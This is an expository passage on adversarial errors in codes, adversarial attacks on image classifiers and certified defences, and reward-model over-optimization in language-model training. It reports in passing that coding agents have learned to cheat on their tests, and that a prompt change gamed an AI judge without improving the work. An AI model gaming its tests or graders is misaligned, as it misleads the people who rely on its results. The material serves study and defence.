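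The Gilbert-Varshamov bound is a lower bound, so the true best rate for chosen errors may be higher. The best general upper bound dated from 1977 until two works lowered it in August 2026. Alrabiah and Guruswami used ideas from quantum communication, while OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented bounds found by an internal AI model. *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (Barg, 2026) showed that the two very different proofs give the same improvement to the simpler of the two 1977 bounds. *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, 2026) soon lowered the upper bound further. In October, *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (Salmon, 2026) determined exactly how low the standard method, a linear program from the 1970s, can push the upper bound.

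The table gives rates for long codewords. Its last column uses Salmon's result.

| Share of bits flipped | Random errors: best rate | Chosen errors: guaranteed rate | Chosen errors: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.831 | 0.714 | 0.825 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.693 |
| 11% | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.414 |
| 12.5% | 0.456 | 0.189 | 0.350 |
| 17.5% | 0.331 | 0.066 | 0.157 |
| 22.5% | 0.231 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
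| 25% | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

The 2026 improvements are small. At 12.5 percent errors, the upper bound on the rate fell from 0.354 to 0.350. *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (Yuan and Zhu, 2026) raised the guaranteed number of codewords in linear codes, the most widely studied kind, by a factor proportional to the codeword length n. Even a factor of 5,000 would let a 5,000-bit codeword carry only about 12 more message bits. The gain in rate vanishes as codewords get longer, so the lower bound on the rate is unchanged in the limit.

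The upper bound on the code rate is more informative here than the lower bound, because it proves that chosen errors reduce the achievable rate more than random errors do. When 2.5 percent of the bits are flipped, the proven bounds allow this extra loss to be almost zero. At 22.5 percent, any code that withstands chosen errors has at most about a ninth of the rate available against random errors. The extra loss may therefore be small against an adversary who can flip few bits, but it becomes severe as the share of flipped bits approaches a quarter.

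### Keeping a secret from the adversary

These losses in rate assume that the adversary knows the code, sees the whole codeword before choosing which bits to flip, and has unlimited computing power. They also assume that the receiver must output a single message. Relaxing some of these assumptions makes the full rate of 1 − H(p) achievable again, even though the adversary still chooses the errors.

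Suppose the sender and receiver share a secret random ordering of the positions and a secret string of random bits. The sender shuffles the codeword, adds the random string to hide its contents and transmits the result. The receiver undoes both steps. The adversary can still flip any 500 positions, but he no longer knows which copies belong together. Unshuffling scatters his flips at random, so the repetition code gets about 9 bits wrong instead of 166. Guruswami and Smith (2009) describe how this method allows rates up to 1 − H(p) with no limit on the adversary's computing power in *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors*.

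This works only if the adversary doesn't learn the secret. At 11 percent errors, a code running at a rate just under 0.50 is well above the 0.414 ceiling, so if the secret leaks, the adversary can confuse at least one pair of messages. The secret is also long. Picking one ordering of 5,000 positions at random takes about 54,000 bits, which is a lot to share in advance for a 1,000-bit message.

Richard Lipton found a way to shorten the shared random string, as Guruswami and Smith (2018) recount in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*. The sender and receiver share only a short random seed, and each uses it to compute a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. This again allows rates up to 1 − H(p), but it needs two further assumptions. The adversary must choose his errors in polynomial time, meaning his computation grows no faster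 than some fixed power of the codeword's length. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, must also exist. Many ciphers similarly rely on an attacker's search taking too much computation.

### Accepting a short list

List decoding lets the receiver return a short list of messages, as long as the right one is on it. It needs no secret and puts no limit on the adversary's knowledge or computing power. An adversary who can corrupt a quarter of the positions can place the received string midway between two codewords, but in a well-chosen code he can't place it near many at once. Codes exist with rates as close to 1 − H(p) as desired. At a rate ε below that limit, the list length needed is proportional to 1/ε.

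The drawback is that someone still has to pick the right message from the list. Also, when Guruswami and Smith wrote, nobody had an explicit construction of binary codes that came close to this limit.

Guruswami and Smith showed how to find the right message on the list when the adversary must choose which bits to flip without seeing the codeword, even if he knows the code and the message. The sender draws random bits that neither the adversary nor the receiver knows beforehand, and uses them to compute a short tag for the message. She then encodes the message, the random bits and the tag together with a linear code, in which the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. Because the code is linear, every wrong entry on the receiver's list differs from the right one by an amount that depends only on which positions the adversary flipped. He chose those positions without knowing the random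 bits, so a wrong entry is very unlikely to have a valid tag.

A message of 64,064 bits needs only 64 random bits and a 64-bit tag. If the list has 100 entries, the chance that any wrong one passes the check is less than 1 in 100 trillion. The decoder can also usually tell when there have been too many flips and report a failure, which is safer than returning a wrong message.

That scheme still depended on list decoding that nobody could do quickly, so Guruswami and Smith used the shuffling trick to build an efficient alternative. The sender shuffles the codeword and hides a heavily protected description of the shuffle in random places inside it. The receiver recovers the description first and then unshuffles the rest. An adversary who can't see the codeword can't tell which positions to corrupt.

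### An adversary with limited computing power or a limited view

An adversary who can read the codeword might locate the hidden description or insert forged ones that look just as valid. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* deals with an adversary who sees the whole codeword but must choose which bits to flip using a circuit of limited size. The limit can be any fixed power of the codeword's length, such as its square or cube, but the designers have to know it in advance. The sender uses private random bits and shares no secret with the receiver. Rates close to 1 − H(p) are then possible with efficient encoding and decoding, though the receiver gets a short list of candidate messages. The construction uses random choices that work with high probability, but Guruswami and Smith knew no efficient way to check that a particular draw had succeeded.

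They also proved that the list is unavoidable above 25 percent errors. In their proof, an adversary picks another codeword at random and tosses a coin for each bit of the transmitted one, either leaving the bit alone or setting it to match the other codeword. This changes at most about a quarter of the bits on average, and the receiver often can't tell which of the two codewords the sender meant. The adversary needs only a small counter to keep the number of flips under a strict limit slightly above a quarter, so restricting the adversary's computing power doesn't prevent the attack.

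Restricting what the adversary sees works better. *Channel Capacity for Adversaries with Computationally Bounded Observations* (Ruzomberka, Wang and Love, 2022) studies an adversary who computes a summary of the codeword with any circuit of polynomial size, then uses unlimited computing power to choose which bits to flip. If the summary is shorter than a fraction 1 − H(p) of the codeword's length, the receiver can recover a single message at rates up to the full 1 − H(p). With 25 percent errors, the best rate is 0.19 if the summary is less than 19 percent as long as the codeword, and zero if the adversary sees the whole codeword. The result assumes that the sender picks her message at random and that the adversary doesn't already know it.

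If the summary is longer and the sender uses no private randomness, the adversary can probably work out the whole codeword. In that case, the best guarantee Ruzomberka and colleagues could cite was the Gilbert-Varshamov rate. The limit on how much the adversary sees therefore has to be reliable, because the protection may drop sharply once he exceeds it.

All these schemes also limit the number of flips. Yasunaga (2018), in *Error Correction by Structural Simplicity*, asked whether a code could work without that limit if a simple enough process produced the errors. He considered errors that an efficient algorithm generates without seeing the code or the codeword, and let the designers tailor the code to that algorithm. If one-way functions exist, some of these errors defeat every efficient code, whatever its rate, because the algorithm can expand a fairly short random seed into a long string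 of flips that no efficient decoder can tell from pure noise.

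## Image classifiers under random noise and under chosen changes

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes such as "horse" and "ship". The distances between these classes are a by-product of its training, whereas the designers of an error-correcting code choose its codewords and so can calculate the distances between them.

The classifier scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of images where two classes tie for the highest score. This is the written boundary, the one the program applies. The true boundary lies where people would change their own answer. An image's safety margin is its distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary, because no smaller change can alter the label.

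A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it can be treated as a list of d = 150,528 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The distance between an image and a changed version of it is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The same classifier often labels images correctly even when they contain plainly visible random noise. The large number of dimensions in an image explains much of this difference.

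### Why a chosen change can be so small

Take the simplest classifier, which has two classes and a linear score:

score(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the image, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. The label is "horse" if the score is positive and "ship" if it is negative. The list w is also the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. A change δ of length r moves the score by

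w · δ = r‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. An optimizer that wants to turn a horse into a ship points the change directly against the gradient, so the score falls by the full r‖w‖.

A random change is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The squared cosines of the angles between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so that average is 1/d. The cosine of the angle between a random change and the gradient therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and the score moves up or down by about r‖w‖/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so a chosen change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

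If an image lies at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, a chosen change of length 1 can reach the boundary. If all the weights are the same size, that change alters each colour value by 1/388 of its range, less than one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store it. A random change about 78 times as long would almost never cross the boundary, because the boundary would still be five standard deviations away.

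The hypothetical system of 100 switches had the same kind of gap, but its ratio was only √100, or 10. With 150,528 dimensions, random search is nearly useless, because the chance that a random direction has even half the effect of the chosen one is below 1 in 10⁹⁴⁰⁰.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks are nonlinear, so their decision boundaries curve. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the √d ratio still holds, up to a constant factor, if the boundary is flat enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, from either side, at its tightest spot. A smaller ball means a more curved boundary.

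They also studied an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions but can combine them freely. The shortest change that alters the label is then about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. An attacker restricted to 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker's, which people may still not notice.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks. Two were versions of a small network called LeNet, one for handwritten digits and one for tiny photographs. The others, VGG-F and VGG-19, classified photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For 1,000 images per network, the researchers computed the shortest change that altered the label, with and without the restriction to random directions. For m between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the measured ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted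 one, and at most 1.04 times for the two ImageNet networks.

This is good evidence for √(d/m), but somewhat weaker evidence for √d, the case of purely random noise (m = 1). The published averages stop at m = d/100, and the theorem requires the flattest boundary when m = 1. The researchers judged flatness from two-dimensional slices because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. For purely random noise they showed a single picture, in which the classifier labeled a cauliflower an "artichoke" only once the noise was clearly visible.

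Another of their demonstrations suggests that restricting the form of a change may not help much. They allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized at random. A mixture too faint to see still made the network output "pineapple".

### Testing a defence against an attack that adapts to it

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker may know. A defence has to withstand every change its threat model allows, but a test covers only some of them.

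An attack that researchers designed before seeing a defence is a bit like a random load, because it doesn't target that defence's weaknesses. Many attacks follow the gradient, for example, and a defence can scramble the gradient without moving the decision boundary any farther from the images. The attack then gets stuck and the measured accuracy rises, but the adversarial examples are as close as before. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can look for them another way.

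*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is completely specified and with full knowledge of it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated all seven.

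Testers can also overestimate a classifier's accuracy under attack if they score each attack separately. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images, and a second fools it on 30 others. Each attack alone suggests an accuracy of 70 percent, but an attacker who uses whichever works on each image lowers it to 40 percent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the best attack against it.

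Even adaptive tests can miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

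Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up under such tests. It repeatedly alters the training images to make the classifier mislabel them, then trains the classifier on the altered images with the correct labels. In a common setup, this makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. It also tends to protect only against the kind of change used in training.

### A margin with a proof

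Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's skill at finding attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and outputs the class that the base classifier assigns to the noisy copies most often.

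Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. No change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations: a normally distributed quantity has a 99 percent chance of falling below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,

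R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all base classifiers that get 99 percent of the original cloud right, the one that misclassifies the most shifted copies has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. That boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the centre of the original cloud. A shift of length 1 is two standard deviations and leaves 63 percent of the copies on the correct side. The share falls to half only when the shift reaches 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same 99 percent gets at least as many shifted copies right, so the smoothed label stays the same for every shift shorter than 1.16.

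This makes R a uniform margin, like the minimum distance of a code. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would give a different label.

The noise has to be far larger than the changes it protects against. In a 224 by 224 image, noise of 0.5 per colour value has a total length of about 194, nearly 170 times the certified radius of 1.16. The base classifier has to recognize images under that much noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with noise of 0.25 got 67 percent of unaltered images right, and 49 percent were both right and certified against every change up to length 0.5. A classifier with noise of 1.0 got 44 percent right, and only 12 percent were certified up to length 3.

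The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling, because nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and left at most a 0.1 percent chance that the certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is slightly under 4σ. Labelling an image without a certificate took only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The procedure may decline to label an image when the vote is close, and an attacker can sometimes cause this with a change inside the certified radius.

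### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a particular set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which there is a proof that no allowed change alters the predicted label.

Two threat models are common. An L2 limit, as in randomized smoothing, caps the overall length of the change. An L∞ limit caps the change to each colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In both, the attacker usually knows everything about the classifier.

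*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects measured results for 186 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard combination of four attacks. The certified results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which builds networks whose scores can change only at a limited rate. Dividing the winning class's lead by the fastest rate at which it can shrink gives a certified radius without sampling. The table shows the most robust classifier in each of *VanillaBench*'s four categories and the best *LipNeXt* results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

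| Images | Allowed change | Kind of figure | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | measured | 75.3% | 93.6% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | measured | 87.3% | 95.5% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | measured | 44.8% | 75.1% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | measured | 62.1% | 78.8% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | certified | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
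| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | certified | 55.8% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | certified | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | certified | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

Measured and certified accuracy can be compared most closely on CIFAR-10 under an L2 limit, where measured accuracy is 87 percent at a radius of 0.5 and certified accuracy is 56 percent at the smaller radius of 0.42. Some of the gap may come from adversarial examples that the attacks failed to find. The rest comes from differences between the networks and from proofs that certify a smaller distance than the true one. Nobody can say how much each contributes.

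For an ImageNet image, a change of 4/255 to every colour value has an L2 length of about 6.1, so a certificate for L2 changes up to 1 covers only a small part of what an L∞ limit of 4/255 allows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that theory limits smoothing to small certified radii under L∞ limits, so smoothing does not easily close this gap.

At larger L2 radii, smoothing does better than LipNeXt, but it requires sampling and has a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues certified 37 percent of ImageNet images at radius 1 in 2019. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 percent at radius 1.5. The strongest ImageNet results in one recent comparison still come from smoothing combined with diffusion models, a type of image generator. *Certified Robustness from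 Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that certifies fewer images but runs 9 to 12 times faster. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports 58 percent at radius 1, but its noise varies by direction and it defines the radius differently, so the figure is not comparable.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet. Robust classifiers score on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the category, than ordinary ones with the same or a similar design. The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later work that nobody submitted may have done better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no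 current defence satisfactorily combines large scale, proof and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle images and text.

More computing power would help, but only slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and reached 73.7 percent accuracy under the L∞ limit of 8/255. The curves they fitted to their results level off near 90 percent. Getting there with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

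### When the picture really has changed

People would score only about 90 percent on the same test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best classifier. Using these labels and GPT-4's, they judged that 727 images no longer fitted their original labels. Some showed nothing recognizable, and for about 39 percent of the 727, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. In those cases the attack had crossed the true boundary as well as the decision boundary, and the benchmark counted a reasonable answer as a mistake. The estimate is rough because it relies on three labellers from one team, but other benchmarks have the same problem.

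Distance between images is a poor guide to what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19. With random noise of the same length, people still see a goldfinch. A classifier certified to keep the same label for every change to this image up to length 19 would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. If it were certified only to a shorter distance, it might still make mistakes on larger changes that people would ignore.

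Certified radii on ImageNet are still far below 19, so the conflict is easier to see on handwritten digits. One digit classifier had a proof that 87 percent of test images would keep their correct labels if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The classifier's labels matched people's on 60 percent of the images altered by a program and on 12 percent of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, and the classifier kept the original labels as guaranteed, but those labels no longer matched how people read the digits.

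A better measure of distance would have to place images that people label alike closer together than images they label differently. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Robust classifiers and people also disagree about images that are not small alterations of photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two robust ImageNet classifiers, for instance as a lion and a race car. For each picture, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two labels. The four classifiers in the study agreed with people 49 to 51 percent of the time, while the majority answer among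 the other participants matched a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time.

The design fixed the classifiers' average agreement with people at 50 percent, because whenever one classifier in a pair agrees with a person, the other disagrees. None of the four did much better than the rest, although the design allowed it. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

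The classifiers' measured robustness concerns small changes to natural photographs, so these results do not contradict it. But among the 17, the more robust classifiers were no closer to people's judgements. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. This has worked better on digits and tiny photographs, but it is still unclear whether it would bring decision boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

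## Reward models and limits on how hard they are optimized

Developers of language models deliberately run a search like the attacker's. They train a neural network to score answers, then look for answers that it scores highly. The scoring network makes mistakes, as image classifiers do, and the search tends to find them even though nobody is attacking.

The scoring network is a reward model, and it learns from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the answers they preferred tend to score higher. Under the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

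1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

so a lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance and a lead of 2 points an 88 percent chance. The score is a proxy for how good people would find the answer.

### A budget for the search

In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy, and its answers are called actions.

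Either way, the answers drift away from those of the base model, which is the language model before any search. KL divergence measures the drift:

KL = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Here Q(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, P(y) is the probability after optimization, and the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In best-of-n selection, an answer at the very top of the range of scores becomes n times as likely as before, while most answers become less likely. If no two answers tie, the sum works out to

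KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so picking the best of 100 answers costs 3.6 nats and picking the best of 60,000 costs 10.0.

In reinforcement learning, developers often cap the KL divergence or subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The reward model is likely to be most accurate on answers like those in its training data, which usually come from a model close to the base model. The written boundary is the KL budget, and the true boundary is the divergence beyond which more optimization makes answers worse.

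A KL budget limits how far the search can move from the base model, but unlike a bridge's load limit, it doesn't directly restrict what causes the failure, which here is the content of the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that distance from the base model isn't enough to rank systems by vulnerability. A reward model that adds the same constant to every correct score may have large errors, but it still ranks answers perfectly, so no amount of optimization does harm. If the base model is already close to an exploit, however, a small change can be enough to reach it. In one production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

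### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is a name for several mechanisms. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four of them in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how each works.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse, which arises when a proxy is partly noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height gets a better team than one picked at random, but a worse team than you would expect from their heights. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead that reflects true quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error variance is one third of the quality variance, three quarters of the lead is real.

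Knowing how the noise is distributed can help. Suppose true quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is quality plus 10 or minus 10, with even odds. An option that scores 11 almost certainly has a quality of 1, and one that scores −8 almost certainly has a quality of 2. The second option is almost certainly better despite its lower score, and estimating quality from the scores would identify it. This correction requires a trustworthy model of the noise, which people who train reward models seldom have.

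Extremal Goodhart happens when the search reaches options unlike those where the proxy worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

Causal Goodhart happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain.

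Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or system that manipulates the proxy for its own ends. For example, a website owner who learns that a search engine counts keywords can fill a page with them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to do this, but coding agents have since learned to cheat on their tests.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization increases, regressional effects tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial effects. If so, passing a test under light optimization may be evidence only that a proxy is robust to noise.

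### The rise and fall of true reward

Researchers had often seen over-optimization before 2022 but had not measured it carefully, because doing so would have meant paying people to grade answers at every stage. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, whose scores were the proxy reward. The large model's score, which they called the gold reward, stood in for the true reward.

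As optimization went on, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × ln d)

The base model's reward counts as zero. The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly the proxy goes wrong. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

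The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats and the gain is back to zero at 16. A budget of 8 nats, twice the ideal, still keeps 83 percent of the peak gain. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. A moderate overshoot therefore loses little of the gain in this setting, rather than causing sudden failure as it would in an overloaded bridge.

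Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters left the peak at almost the same divergence. Training the reward models on more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they performed little better than chance, whatever their size.

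At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a KL budget that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

Developers can also keep the margin from shrinking by collecting fresh comparisons during training. If they retrain the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of b × d × ln k. That calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it must fail for large enough k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases.

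The same pattern appears in training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true reward. But when Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized proxies of varying quality in small simulated environments such as grids and trees for *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of their experiments. In their geometric explanation of the fall, the possible policies form a many-sided solid, and optimization pushes towards the corner farthest in the proxy's direction. A small change in that direction can move the best corner to a different part of the solid, where true reward is much lower.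 They also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall if designers can bound the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's.

Newer reward models have not removed the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories and used their verdicts to train a story writer. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced a writer with a lower peak rating. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating from a larger gold judge peaked at 803, compared with 961 for the matching judge that answered at once, and fell to 501 by the end of training. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the version rated 803 would beat the version rated 501 about 85 percent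 of the time.

The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge is also a model, trained on Reddit votes, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of stories is evidence only of a pointwise margin, and the writer kept producing stories outside that set.

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. Gao and colleagues did predict part of their curve, but they could measure the gold reward as often as they liked. Maier and colleagues seem to be right that developers without such a measurement can't predict the peak, but that doesn't determine where to set the limit.

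### How much search the data can support

Developers always know how many comparisons they collected, so they could base the budget on that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

Their model is deliberately simple and resembles one in which Marklund and colleagues proved that optimizing a fixed objective can end in catastrophe. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant, and the base model picks among those without regard to their reward. The gain then has two upper limits.

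The budget sets one of them, at σ√(2K). The proof is short:

1. If optimization moves a distribution by at most K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K + ln(old average of e^f). This is a standard inequality.
2. Let f be t times an answer's lead over the average reward, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the old average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), so t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
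3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a budget of 8 nats at most 4σ.

The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and they provide no information about other answers. The optimizer can at best pick the best answer it has information about, which limits the average gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). This limit grows as slowly as the gain from blind search.

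Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimizing the proxy. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6. Five hundred times as much data only about doubles the budget, and doubling it again would take 90 billion comparisons. If only 1 percent of answers are relevant to a given prompt, each budget shrinks by 4.6 nats.

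The data ceiling is nearly achievable. With 300,000 comparisons, one can compare every pair among 774 answers, which ranks them all. When K and pM are large, the gain from such a scheme is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Noisy preferences slow this down but don't change the form of the law.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

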